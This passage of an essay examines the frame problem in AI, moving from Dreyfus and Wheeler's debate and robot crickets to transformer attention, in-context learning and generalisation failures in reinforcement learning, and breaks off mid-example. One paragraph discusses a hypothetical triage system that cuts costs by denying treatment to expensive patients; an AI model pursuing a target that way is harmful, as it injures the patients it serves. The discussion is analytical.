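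Real crickets are more complicated. Webb and Harrison claimed only that the evidence at the time did not require an explanation more complex than their robot. In *Robot models of cricket auditory behaviour*, Webb and Reeve (2009) still found "surprisingly little consensus" on how crickets control their turns. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* (Hedwig, 2016) describes a small network in the cricket's brain that detects the song. One pathway carries each pulse of sound directly to a neuron, and another delays it by about 40 milliseconds, the normal time from one pulse to the next. The neuron responds 2.3 times as strongly when a new pulse coincides with the delayed signal from the previous one. Steering may be a separate, faster reflex that this network adjusts.

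Behavioural experiments support this division of labour. In *Tolerant pattern recognition*, Bent and Hedwig (2021) tethered female crickets on a ball that turned under their feet and played them chirps. The crickets barely responded to distorted chirps alone, but when normal chirps alternated with distorted ones, they steered towards both, and almost as strongly towards the distorted ones. This could help a female keep track of a male when obstacles garble his song. It also means that something in her registers that she has heard a male and changes how she responds to other sounds, which is closer to an explicit representation of context than anything in the robot. It is therefore doubtful that Webb's circuit explains how crickets behave, but it still shows that a machine can act appropriately in a context without representing it.

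A cricket may not have context in the human sense. Wheeler accepts that evolution alone presumably sets an insect's norms, whereas culture also shapes ours, but he argues that similar mechanisms could underlie both, and that a learned mechanism could carry its context in the same way as an inherited one. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher objected that context belongs to whole agents and that Wheeler was also attributing it to their parts. Wheeler replied that such parts help to explain how the whole agent can be sensitive to context when none of them represents it, and that this does not reduce the agent to its parts.

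### Brooks's robots and Pengi

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in 1986 that a robot should use the world as its own model. Dreyfus reports that Brooks's robots kept consulting their sensors and had no internal description that could go out of date. This removes part of the frame problem, because a tea robot that looks for the spoon whenever it needs it does not have to infer that the spoon moved with the cup. But the robot still has to look for the right thing, and Brooks's robots responded only to the few fixed features that their sensors could pick up.

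Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Agre drew on Heidegger's account of everyday activity, which Dreyfus had presented in a talk at MIT. Pengi represented the roles that blocks could play for the player, such as being close enough to kick, rather than tracking each block as a separate object with its own properties. Each role had a rule for how to respond, and because any block could fill a role, the program did not need a separate rule for each block. But Pengi could not learn, and Agre had chosen the roles in advance.

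Dreyfus calls Brooks's approach an important advance, but concludes that his robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. He reaches the same conclusion about Pengi. In both cases the builders had fixed in advance everything that could be relevant, so the machines never had to deal with a change in what mattered. The same is true of the robot cricket, which will follow a loudspeaker as readily as it would a male cricket. Webb built it to respond to the sound that real crickets evolved to follow.

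Brooks tried to go further when he and Dennett began work on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus says that it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had lacked graduate students and progressed more slowly than expected. Dreyfus was not a neutral judge, since he had predicted such failures for decades, and one abandoned project is weak evidence about a whole approach. But Brooks himself was willing to consider that researchers were missing something fundamental about biological systems.

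### Within a context and between contexts

These successes and failures fit Wheeler's distinction between two parts of the frame problem. The intra-context problem is to explain how a purely mechanical system could act appropriately, flexibly and fluidly within a context. The inter-context problem is to explain how it could do so when it may always have to adapt to new contexts and the number of possible contexts is indeterminate.

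A special-purpose mechanism can solve the intra-context problem because it does not have to search for what is relevant. The robot cricket does not search a list of sounds for the right one, since other sounds have little effect on its motors. An engineer could give a tea robot a set of such mechanisms, perhaps one for filling cups, one for wiping shelves and one for moving quietly when somebody is asleep. Each would respond to its own cue, and its context would be built into its design.

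But if a pipe bursts above the kitchen, the robot may have no mechanism that responds, or the sound of running water may trigger the one for filling the kettle. The engineer could add a mechanism for burst pipes, but that would only add one context to the list. A component that selected among the mechanisms would not help either, because none of them suits the new situation. This is why Wheeler finds it mysterious how any collection of purely special-purpose mechanisms could solve the inter-context problem.

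Even in familiar situations, the mechanisms can interfere with one another. In *Integrating sensorimotor systems in a robot model of cricket behavior*, Webb and Harrison added a second reflex to a robot cricket that turned towards sound. Many insects have this reflex, which makes them turn with the view when all of it swings to one side. It normally corrects accidental changes of course, but whenever the robot turned towards the sound, its view swung round and the reflex began to turn it back.

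Webb and Harrison made each turn towards the sound briefly switch off the visual reflex. The alternative was to predict the visual effect of each turn and subtract it, but that effect depends on the patterns in view. Webb and Harrison then made the robot's left motor run 20% faster than the right. Without the visual reflex, the robot reached the loudspeaker in only five of ten trials. They report that with the reflex, it tracked the sound about as well as it had before they added the fault.

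The remedy worked because two people had identified the conflict and decided which reflex should take priority. With ten reflexes, 45 pairs could conflict, and the right priority for a pair might depend on the situation. A cricket fleeing a predator presumably should not stop to respond to a song.

### Continuous reciprocal causation

For the inter-context problem, Wheeler turns to systems whose parts do not have fixed jobs. He proposes that such systems could adapt to new contexts through what the philosopher Andy Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation. This occurs when two conditions hold:

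- The contribution of each part partly determines, and partly depends on, the contributions of many other parts
- These contributions can change radically over time

Wheeler's example is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network that Husbands and colleagues described in 1998. In a more conventional network, neurons excite or inhibit one another by sending signals along connections. A GasNet also contains a simulated gas, modelled on chemicals that diffuse through the brain. Activity in the network can release the gas, which spreads and changes how nearby neurons respond to their inputs. This changes the neurons' activity, which can affect the release of more gas.

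The researchers used simulated evolution to design GasNets that controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Many of the successful networks had only a few visual receptors, neurons and connections, but their behaviour was often complex. In some, groups of neurons oscillated at a rate that depended on how the gas spread, while the spread of the gas depended on the neurons' activity. The same neurons could therefore work as different circuits at different times.

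Wheeler is drawn to networks that reorganise themselves because they might form a mechanism that nobody had built in, which a fixed set of mechanisms cannot do when a situation suits none of them. He admits that the evidence is "far from decisive" and says only that it seems plausible that such systems underlie open-ended adaptation.

The GasNets performed only homing and discrimination tasks, so they never had to deal with an open-ended range of contexts. They show that a network can reorganise itself, but not that it will do so in a way that suits an unfamiliar situation. Continual interaction between parts is not enough to make a system adapt, since the parts of a thunderstorm also interact continually and a storm does not adapt to anything. Wheeler adds the condition that selection or learning must tune the system appropriately, and his account of adaptation depends mostly on this condition.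 He does not explain how tuning a system on the contexts it has met would prepare it for new ones.

### Whether a machine may use any representations

Dreyfus made a different complaint in his review of Wheeler's earlier book, from 2005, which gave a role to what Wheeler called action-oriented representations. Wheeler illustrates them with a robot that Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 to reach a light without hitting anything. Its main visual system detects only motion, so it cannot detect obstacles when the robot is standing still. As the robot moves, it uses the apparent motion of the obstacles to build a temporary map of their directions. It combines this map with the direction of the light and chooses the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle it has detected. Then it moves again and makes a new map.

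The map is a representation, but it contains very little. It records only which directions to avoid, measured from the robot itself, and this information is useful only for steering towards the light. The robot never calculates or stores an obstacle's shape or absolute position. The map doesn't represent the context either, because it doesn't include the robot's task of reaching a light. As in the robot cricket, that task is built into how the whole mechanism works.

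Dreyfus objected that such representations bring the frame problem back. A system that contains or can generate many of them has to determine which are relevant now and track how their relevance changes. Wheeler replied that the special-purpose mechanism deals with the intra-context problem, whether or not it uses representations. That reply is convincing for Franceschini's robot, which makes one kind of map for one purpose and discards it after use, so it has no store of maps to search. Dreyfus's objection would apply to a robot that had different maps for many activities and had to choose among them, but that choice is part of the inter-context problem, which Wheeler never expected the maps to solve.

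Dreyfus also thought that Wheeler had missed something more basic than skill or problem-solving. He called it background coping, a general familiarity with the world that lets people find their way around without using representations. For example, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the teacher is drawn to open the windows. The teacher does not have to infer that writing on the board does not affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows".

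This familiarity comes from the feedback between experience and perception that Merleau-Ponty called the intentional arc. Dreyfus needed a physical mechanism for it, and he found one in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in the brains of rabbits. Dreyfus describes the model like this:

1. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, such as a carrot. This strengthens connections between neurons in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells.
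2. When the rabbit next looks for food and meets the smell, activity spreads through the whole bulb. It then tends towards a stable pattern, called an attractor, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.
3. The attractor reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit in the past, rather than the chemical details of the smell. It readies the rabbit to eat the carrot, or perhaps to carry it off.
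4. If the action is going badly, the brain moves to another attractor and the rabbit tries something else.
5. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the others shift a little as well.

The model has no separate record about carrots to retrieve, and it does not first identify a smell and then look up its importance. Freeman programmed the model on a computer, but he did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections produce an attractor. Dreyfus adds that the model needs reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot and eats it, which is a large part of the task.

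Dreyfus himself makes the more speculative step from rabbits to people who move between contexts. He suggests that situations that have mattered to us before remain at the edge of our attention and can draw us back. In the brain, this might correspond to the influence of other attractors on the current one. If so, it would explain how a teacher could turn from a lesson to a familiar fire alarm. It would not obviously explain how people cope with a kind of situation that has never mattered to them, which is the harder part of the inter-context problem.

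In his reply, Wheeler agrees that background coping makes sensitivity to context possible and admits that he neglected it. He also considers Freeman's model an example of continuous reciprocal causation, which he thinks involves no representations. Explaining a system by its representations requires identifying which parts produce information and which use it, and this becomes difficult when every part's role keeps changing. Wheeler still thinks that one system could use representations at some times and continuous reciprocal causation at others, and he cites early signs that some GasNets do.

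Dreyfus and Wheeler still disagree about action within a context. Dreyfus thinks Freeman's kind of brain activity explains this too, while Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms are just as basic. Wheeler has the better evidence here, since the robots he cites work without anything like a rabbit's brain, though only in the contexts they were designed for.

### The missing machine

Neither philosopher could point to a machine that adapts to an open-ended range of contexts. Dreyfus doubted that anyone would build one that could act intelligently in the human world. What matters to people depends on their needs, bodies, pleasures, pains and culture. He argued that a machine would have to include a model of all this before the right things could matter to it, and that nobody had any chance of building such a model.

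This requirement may be too strict. Webb's robot has no desire to mate, yet it responds to the sound that matters to a female cricket, because Webb copied the relevant parts of the cricket's ears and nerves. A machine might likewise respond to much of what matters to people without sharing their needs, if it had another source of information about them. Dreyfus considered one such source, a detailed simulation of the body and brain. Language models, which learn from a vast record of what people have written, are another candidate that neither he nor Wheeler discussed.

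## How a language model weighs context

A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, often trillions of words. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses. No one specifies at either stage which words matter to which others. The model learns this itself, mainly through a mechanism called attention. Attention is the central part of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

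### From scores to weights

Millière and Buckner illustrate attention with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". To continue it sensibly, a model has to connect "it" with "class". Inside the model, each token has a vector, or list of numbers, which starts out as a general-purpose entry for that token. Attention updates the vector for "it" with information from other tokens:

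1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training. This produces three new vectors for each token, called its query, its key and its value.
2. The model compares the query of "it" with the key of each token by taking their dot product. It multiplies the first number in one by the first number in the other, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. It divides the total by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, so that longer vectors do not automatically produce larger scores.
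3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. It uses this weighted sum to update the vector for "it".

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the formula for the whole operation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. If s_ij is the score of token j for token i, softmax gives token j this weight:

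α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The sum runs over every token k that token i can draw on. In a model that generates text, those are normally token i itself and the tokens before it.

Suppose the model divides the weight among only "student", "chose" and "class", and each vector has four numbers. Let the query of "it" and the key of "class" both be (1, 1, 1, 1). Their dot product is 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. If the key of "student" is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the key of "chose" is (1, 1, −1, −1), both score 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, "class" gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79% of the weight. The other two get about 11% each, so most of what the model adds to "it" comes from "class".

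The same score gives a token a much smaller share of attention in a longer text. If 100 other tokens score 0, "class" gets 7.39 / 107.39, or about 7%. The irrelevant tokens together get 93%, although each gets less than 1%. To regain its 79%, "class" would need exp(s) to be 50 times as large, because there are 50 times as many other tokens. Its score would have to rise to 2 + ln 50, or about 5.9. With a million other tokens, it would need a score of about 15.1. The required score rises slowly, but to reach it, the model must have learned queries and keys that separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones by that much.

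A transformer applies attention many times. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned tables and therefore its own standard of relevance. One head might connect verbs with their subjects and another pronouns with what they refer to. The next layer repeats the process with the updated vectors. In "Out of the cave flew a bat", the vector for "bat" can start out ambiguous between the animal and the sports equipment, and attention to "cave" and "flew" can make it more specific. Repeated attention is roughly a learned version of Papert's method of solving for several unknowns together.

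### No rule for where to look

Attention scores every token in the context window at once, so a language model does not need the prior rule that Dreyfus demanded for selecting what to look at. It also avoids the dilemma Wheeler reported about fetching items from memory, because it goes through everything in the window. If the window contains tonight's football result and a question about beer in a friend's fridge, the model scores the two against each other, even if they seem unrelated.

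People probably don't survey all their beliefs the way attention compares the tokens in a text. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, calls it implausible that we do, because it would take more time and computing power than we have. Computers can make all the comparisons for a long text, but the number grows much faster than the text does. Each attention head makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for one ten times as long. Attention also doesn't meet Dennett's requirement that a system genuinely ignore most of what it knows, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens still have some influence.

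"Class" scored 2 because of the numbers in the learned tables, not because the formula itself determines which tokens are relevant. Training produced those numbers because they improved the model's predictions or answers. The scores also depend on the text, so a tea robot's model can give the bare patch of shelf more weight after the instruction "clean the cupboard" than after "make tea". But the tables that convert an instruction into scores stay the same when the robot enters an unfamiliar situation. The regress ends because the mechanism applies no further rule, and whether it gives the most weight to the right tokens depends on what the model has learned.

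Attention also cannot score anything outside the window. The model may have learned in training that rattling crockery wakes children, and it can use this without being given it in the prompt. But its training could not have included the fact that a child is asleep next door this afternoon. An instruction or a microphone could supply that fact. The robot could also go and look, but only if something already in the window led it to do so.

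### Inferring the situation from the text

A model can do a task that nobody has named. Given the lines "cup: tasse" and "spoon: cuillère", followed by "kettle:", it will probably translate "kettle" into French. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its context window while the numbers it learned in training stay the same.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in 2021. Each training text, they suggested, reflects something hidden, such as its topic or the kind of document it is, and a good predictor has to infer this from the words so far. A model that has learned to do so will treat a list of examples in the same way. If c is a possible hidden situation and x is the text so far, Bayes' formula gives the probability of c:

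P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / Σ_c′ P(x | c′) P(c′)

P(c) is how common the situation is in the training text, and P(x | c) is how likely the text would be in that situation. The predictor then averages over the possible situations to find the probability of the next token, y:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

Suppose a predictor was trained only on texts about kitchen work, 20% about making tea and 80% about cleaning. Each of the words "kettle", "milk" and "pot" is four times as likely to appear in a text about tea as in one about cleaning, and each is independent evidence. The odds in favour of tea start at 1 to 4. "Kettle" makes them even, "milk" raises them to 4 to 1 and "pot" to 16 to 1. The predictor now gives tea a probability of 94%, although none of the three words states the task.

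This predictor would do badly if a pipe burst, because none of its training texts was about burst pipes. If the prior probability of that situation, P(c), is 0, then P(c | x) is also 0, whatever the text x contains. The probabilities of tea and cleaning would still add up to 1, so the predictor could be confident that the situation was making tea even if the text described a flooded kitchen. A real language model is unlikely to be so rigid, because it has no fixed list of situations. It may be able to combine what it learned about leaks from one text with what it learned about kitchens from another.

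Xie and colleagues derived their result under simplifying assumptions and experimented with small models on artificial text. Their theory describes what a good predictor would do, but a model could make the same predictions without storing a probability for each situation. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model to find out what it represents.

### Reading information inside the network

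Probing is one way to study how a language model weighs context. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes a text, and train a second program to recover some property of the text from them. Much of the evidence that Millière and Buckner review concerns grammar. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular, so the model has to keep track of whether the subject is plural.

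If a probe recovers this fact, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. Similarly, the heat of a computer's case can show how hard the computer is working, but the computer does not use that heat in its calculations. A better test is to change the activations and see what happens. Millière and Buckner report that in 2022 Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using that information.

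Whether a subject is singular or plural is a very small part of a situation. To show that a tea robot's model represents its task, researchers would have to recover "making tea" from the model's activations, change only that information to "cleaning" while leaving the text alone, and find that the robot's plan changed to match. Success with grammar makes such a result more plausible but does not establish it.

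Even then, the representation would probably not be explicit. An explicit representation must be separate and readable, and the network must use it. The erasure experiment shows that a network can depend on a piece of information, and a probe makes that information readable in a limited sense. Separateness is harder to establish, because many parts of a network may help represent one piece of information, and each part may help represent several.

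*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* described this in a network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its nodes roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no such interpretation. The paper also argued that teaching a network one more fact could change what some of its existing nodes responded to. In an ordinary program, by contrast, an entry reading "task: tea" keeps its meaning when the programmer adds an entry about coffee.

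Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, go further and deny that networks encode representations of outside things. Engineers often take activations from one network and use them for another task, but Beckmann and colleagues call these representations "for the scientist". Their usefulness shows only that the activations contain relevant material. The erasure experiment counts against a strong form of this view, because the network itself depended on the information. Still, a network may depend on a pattern that doesn't stand for anything, and philosophers disagree about what else representation requires.

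For an engineer, the practical difference is a matter of degree. The engineer has to find the relevant pattern and check that changing it has the expected effect and leaves other behaviour unchanged, rather than just edit one entry.

### Whether networks have a frame problem

Philosophers ask both whether a network will respond to the right things and whether it understands them. The philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine called Blockhead shows that a system could do the first without the second. Blockhead holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. It would pass any test of conversation, but hardly anyone would credit it with understanding. Language models are not Blockheads, according to Millière and Buckner, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that is not in their training data. Even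 so, tests of a model's behaviour may not show whether it understands.

Some researchers have thought that networks avoid the frame problem altogether. *Reinforcement Learning and the Frame Problem*, a 2005 conference paper, traces the problem to the nature of symbolic processing. When a student suggested that networks do not have the problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1997), in *Re: The Frame Problem*, agreed. He added that networks clearly could not do many other things that people can, such as calculate, draw inferences or speak. Language models now do all of these, so his reservation mostly no longer applies. The student was right about the original problem in logic, because a network that contains no axioms does not need frame axioms.

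The wider relevance problem is harder to avoid. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) concluded that it is no less serious for connectionist models, which use neural networks to model thought, than for symbolic ones. They doubted that networks could encode and process large amounts of information with a complex structure, because a network spreads each piece of information across many nodes. They also questioned whether the small models of the time could grow to a realistic size.

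These doubts about what networks could do now look weak. Millière and Buckner report that leading language models have matched or exceeded people on benchmarks of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. A high score can mislead, since similar questions may have been in the training data, or the model may be using a superficial pattern that correlates with the right answers. But it is hard to see how models could do so much with text if they could not handle complex information on a large scale.

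Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, gives a different reason to think the problem is general. He defends symbolic models against the charge that they cannot deal with relevance. He argues that some versions of the charge depend on crediting people with abilities they are unlikely to have, and that others describe hard research problems that any satisfactory account of cognition has to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two papers when it extends the problem to networks, this one and Haselager and Van Rappard's.

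Samuels's point is about explanation, so good performance does not answer it. The attention formula explains how a model turns scores into weights, but not why training produced scores that are often useful or when they will stop being useful. An engineer with a working tea robot might not mind, but someone who wants to predict how the robot will behave in a flooded kitchen needs that explanation.

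### What counts as the same

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had raised a similar worry in 1988. A network is useful only if it generalises, which means giving new inputs the same output that it learned for others of the same type. But the examples it learns from don't determine which inputs are of the same type. They compare this to intelligence-test questions that ask how a sequence continues. After 1, 2, 4, most people would say 8, because the numbers double. But 7 also fits, because the steps could be 1, 2, 3. A network that answers 7 has generalised, but differently from most people, and the difference may go unnoticed until it gives that answer.

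Designers can build a network to learn only the generalisations they consider reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus object that such a network shows the intelligence its designer built in for one context but lacks the common sense to adapt to others. They suggest that a network might have to resemble the human brain in size, structure and initial connections to share our sense of what is appropriate. To learn this sense from its own experience, they add, it must also have our needs and emotions, and a body that can be injured.

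Tests show that networks can generalise in unexpected ways. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse, but they also report successes. Ahuja and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained only on text where each verb is next to its subject could still match the two when many words came between them. The training text was equally consistent with a rule about neighbouring words, but the models generalised as an English speaker would.

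The claim about bodies looks too strong if it concerns behaviour. Language models have no needs and cannot be injured, and their designers did not list the acceptable generalisations, yet the models continue most everyday text in ways that people find appropriate. They learned from text written by people with needs and bodies, and from other people's rankings of their responses. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could reply that the model's judgement is borrowed, since it has not learned what matters from a life of its own. That may be a good reason to deny that the model understands, but borrowed judgement can still produce the right action. It is less likely to do so in a situation that neither the text nor the rankings cover.

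### Text and the situation around it

A model can draw on people's judgement about the present situation only if it receives the relevant facts. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes context, which includes people's purposes, experience and surroundings, from co-text, which is the text around a word. Someone who writes "This is a very insightful paper" may be sincere or sarcastic. The sentence alone does not show which, but a reader who knows the writer might be able to tell. Durt argues that a language model has only co-text, and that sensors and motors would not change this because they would only give it more data to relate to other data.

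Durt accepts that models appear to handle relevance well, because statistical patterns in text often match the way people understand context. He thinks co-text makes up for the missing context remarkably well, because people's use of language is closely tied to the situations in which they use it. Researchers could test this claim about behaviour, for instance by giving a model the remark about the paper, first alone and then with the writer's earlier messages, and comparing its interpretations with what the writer meant.

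Durt makes a separate claim that models do not understand language. The computer scientist Christopher Manning gives the example of a person who has never seen or heard a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, but learns part of the word's meaning from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that a model can also learn meanings from the connections between words. Durt replies that the explanation helps only because the person already understands words such as "oboe". Somebody who knew only how the symbols relate to one another would be like a person who knows no Chinese looking at a Chinese book.

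A model could define "shehnai" perfectly under either account, so testing its definition can't decide between them. The tea robot's behavior can't decide between them either. If a microphone picks up a child's breathing next door and the robot puts the cups down quietly, it has responded to what matters, whether or not it processed the signal only as more co-text.

### Relevance without care

Shakeri, who also draws on Heidegger, accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem that Dreyfus identified, but he objects to the kind of relevance they compute. He writes that attention works by "*demanding* relevance through dot products rather than *caring* about it". Care is Heidegger's term for the way people are concerned with what matters to them, and Shakeri connects it with the knowledge that we will die. A model has no such stake in anything. Shakeri also objects that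 softmax puts every token on a single scale, so it cannot represent things that matter in ways that cannot be compared.

Shakeri attributes some failures to a lack of care. A medical triage system told to cut costs might do so by denying treatment to expensive patients. He argues that without care, no AI system can recognise that optimising was the wrong approach in the first place. If this is a prediction about behaviour, it can be tested. Some systems do pursue a bad target without objection. But a language model given the same instruction could write that the target is wrong, since many people have written such things, and researchers can measure how reliably it does so.

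Shakeri does not offer care as a causal alternative to ordinary explanations, such as a badly specified goal, and he admits that people and institutions often pursue targets without questioning them. But he thinks a manager who does this may feel that something is wrong, whereas a machine feels nothing. This is a claim about what the machine is, and its outputs alone cannot confirm or refute it.

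The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions solve the relevance problem in nature by quickly drawing our attention to the features that matter, an idea Seager develops in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*. Someone frightened by a dark shape on the path, for instance, is unlikely to think about the weather. But if the role of emotion is to direct attention, a learned scoring mechanism might fill part of that role without feeling anything. Shakeri answers a similar suggestion by saying that a machine would have the function of emotion without its substance, but the function may be enough for deciding what a robot attends to.

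### Whether networks prove Dreyfus right

Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw early on that neural networks could support their view. Frank Rosenblatt, who built a simple learning network called the perceptron in the 1950s, had argued that building a system that learns a behaviour would be easier than specifying it formally. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that if networks fulfilled their promise, they might show that Rosenblatt and Heidegger were right to think we act intelligently without a theory of the world. Fodor and Pylyshyn, critics of connectionism, remarked that it gave "solace" to philosophers such as the Dreyfus brothers.

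Language models respond to context across a very wide range of text without anything like Cyc's hand-written microtheories. This largely supports Dreyfus's view that sensitivity to context does not have to come from stored rules, although it cannot show that a better set of rules would have failed. But it counts against his doubt that a machine could pick out what matters to people without a model of their bodies and culture, unless its training has in effect given it one.

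The same progress can therefore also count against Dreyfus. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid argue that systems which combine learning with explicit knowledge have come closer to disproving what he said about common sense, but only in "an almost imposter-type way". One of their examples is a voice assistant that answers a question about traffic by using the person's location and live data. This is weak evidence against Dreyfus, because developers could have decided in advance that these matter for traffic. Language models are a better test because their developers did not specify which facts bear on each question. Whether a model attends to the right facts in an unfamiliar situation therefore depends on what it learned in training.

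## Why training leaves open what matters in a new situation

Training adjusts a policy based on how well it does in the training situations. If two policies do equally well in all of those, the results give no reason to prefer either, even if they would act differently elsewhere. Suppose a tea robot was trained in kitchens where the tea always stood beside the kettle. It may have learned to find the tea, or to pick up whatever stands beside the kettle. We could tell which only by testing it in a kitchen where the tea is somewhere else.

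### Families of tasks

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. To study new situations, they use a family of such tasks, called a contextual Markov decision process. A context c specifies one task in the family and stays fixed during an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The rewards, the effects of actions, the starting state and what the agent observes can all differ between contexts.

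In Kirk and colleagues' example of medical treatment, each patient is a context because patients react differently to the same treatment and have different test results. A policy trained on some patients then has to treat others. For a self-driving car, the destination changes the rewards, the road surface changes the effects of steering and braking, and the weather changes what the cameras pick up.

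Let R(π, C) be the expected return of a policy π over a set of contexts C, which is the total reward it can expect in an episode, averaged over those contexts. The generalisation gap is the difference between training contexts and new ones:

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_new)

A policy that averages 90 points in training contexts and 60 in new ones has a generalization gap of 30 points. A small gap does not necessarily mean the policy is good. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about 0 because it does equally badly in both, and a gap may also be small because the new contexts are easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy mainly by its return in new contexts and using the gap as a supplement.

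They also think that guaranteeing good results in new contexts is almost certainly impossible without further assumptions, because someone could design a family of contexts in which the new ones have nothing useful in common with the old. A common assumption is that old and new contexts are drawn at random from the same distribution. Even under this assumption, which is about as favourable as any, training can still produce the wrong kind of policy.

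### When a visible task is partly hidden

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) explains this with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo. Every zoo provides a hand-drawn map showing where they are. The robot can follow the map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. With enough practice it can read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so it learns to follow the map because that earns more reward there. If it can read only 80% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better to peek, but it has been trained to follow the map instead.

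The map contains all the information the robot needs, so nothing about the task is hidden in the usual sense. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read unfamiliar maps. Ghosh and colleagues treat this lack of knowledge as if it were a hidden part of the environment. A task in which the agent cannot observe the whole state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. They call their version the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the limits of the agent's knowledge:

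1. The training data D leave several decision processes possible. Each one, M, has a probability P(M | D).
2. At the start of an episode, chance selects one of them according to these probabilities.
3. The agent acts in that process until the episode ends. It observes the state, but not which process it is in.

If J_M(π) is the expected return of a policy in the process M, its expected return in the epistemic POMDP is:

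J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) J_M(π)

A policy's expected return in new contexts is its average return across everything the training data leave possible, weighted by probability, provided that the probabilities started from sound assumptions. The policy with the highest average is therefore the best for new contexts, but it may not be the best for the training contexts.

Such a policy may need to gather information first. Suppose the tea is in either the upper or the lower cupboard, and the robot's training leaves both equally likely. Opening the correct cupboard earns 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 10, and asking somebody first loses 1. In either kitchen, the best policy is to open the correct cupboard immediately, for 10 points, since asking first leads to only 9. But a robot that does not know which kitchen it is in averages 0 points by guessing and 9 by asking. Ghosh and colleagues prove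 more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. An agent that learns only what works best in familiar kitchens may therefore never learn to ask.

A related failure occurred in a picture-labelling task. The agent guessed a picture's label until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard training method produced a policy that always gave the same label to the same picture, so when it mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the mistake at every turn. A variant that tried its next most likely label after a wrong guess did as well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

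Ghosh and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they trained four policies on overlapping samples of a video game's levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. They tested it in four games where earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. The combined policy beat a standard one on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. Some of the improvement may have come simply from using several policies, because in one game four policies without the penalty also beat the standard one, though by less. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a crude approximation to the full calculation. Even the full calculation, like the predictor trained only on texts about kitchen work, is limited to the possibilities it includes.

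### Two rules that fit the same data

Take an agent that sorts the messages arriving in an office. In its training data, every message sent by the manager is marked urgent, and no other message is. Two rules fit all the examples:

- Put a message in the priority folder if the manager sent it
- Put a message in the priority folder if it is marked urgent

The office wants the sender rule. Bayes' formula, written in terms of odds, shows what the training data contribute:

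new odds = old odds × P(example | sender rule) / P(example | urgency rule)

Both rules put every training message in the same folder, so the last fraction is always 1. The odds are the same after ten million messages as before the first, and the learner's initial preference determines which rule it ends up with. A bright red mark may be easier to pick up than a name, so suppose the learner favours the urgency rule by 9 to 1.

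The agent then moves to an office where the two features come apart in half the messages. Sometimes the manager leaves out the mark, and sometimes other people use it. The urgency rule gets exactly these messages wrong, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Now suppose that somebody tells the agent which folder each message belonged in, and that this feedback is correct 95% of the time. Two telling messages with correct feedback are enough to change the verdict:

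1. The odds in favour of the sender rule start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.
2. Feedback that supports the sender rule is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely if that rule is right. The odds become 19 to 9, or 68%.
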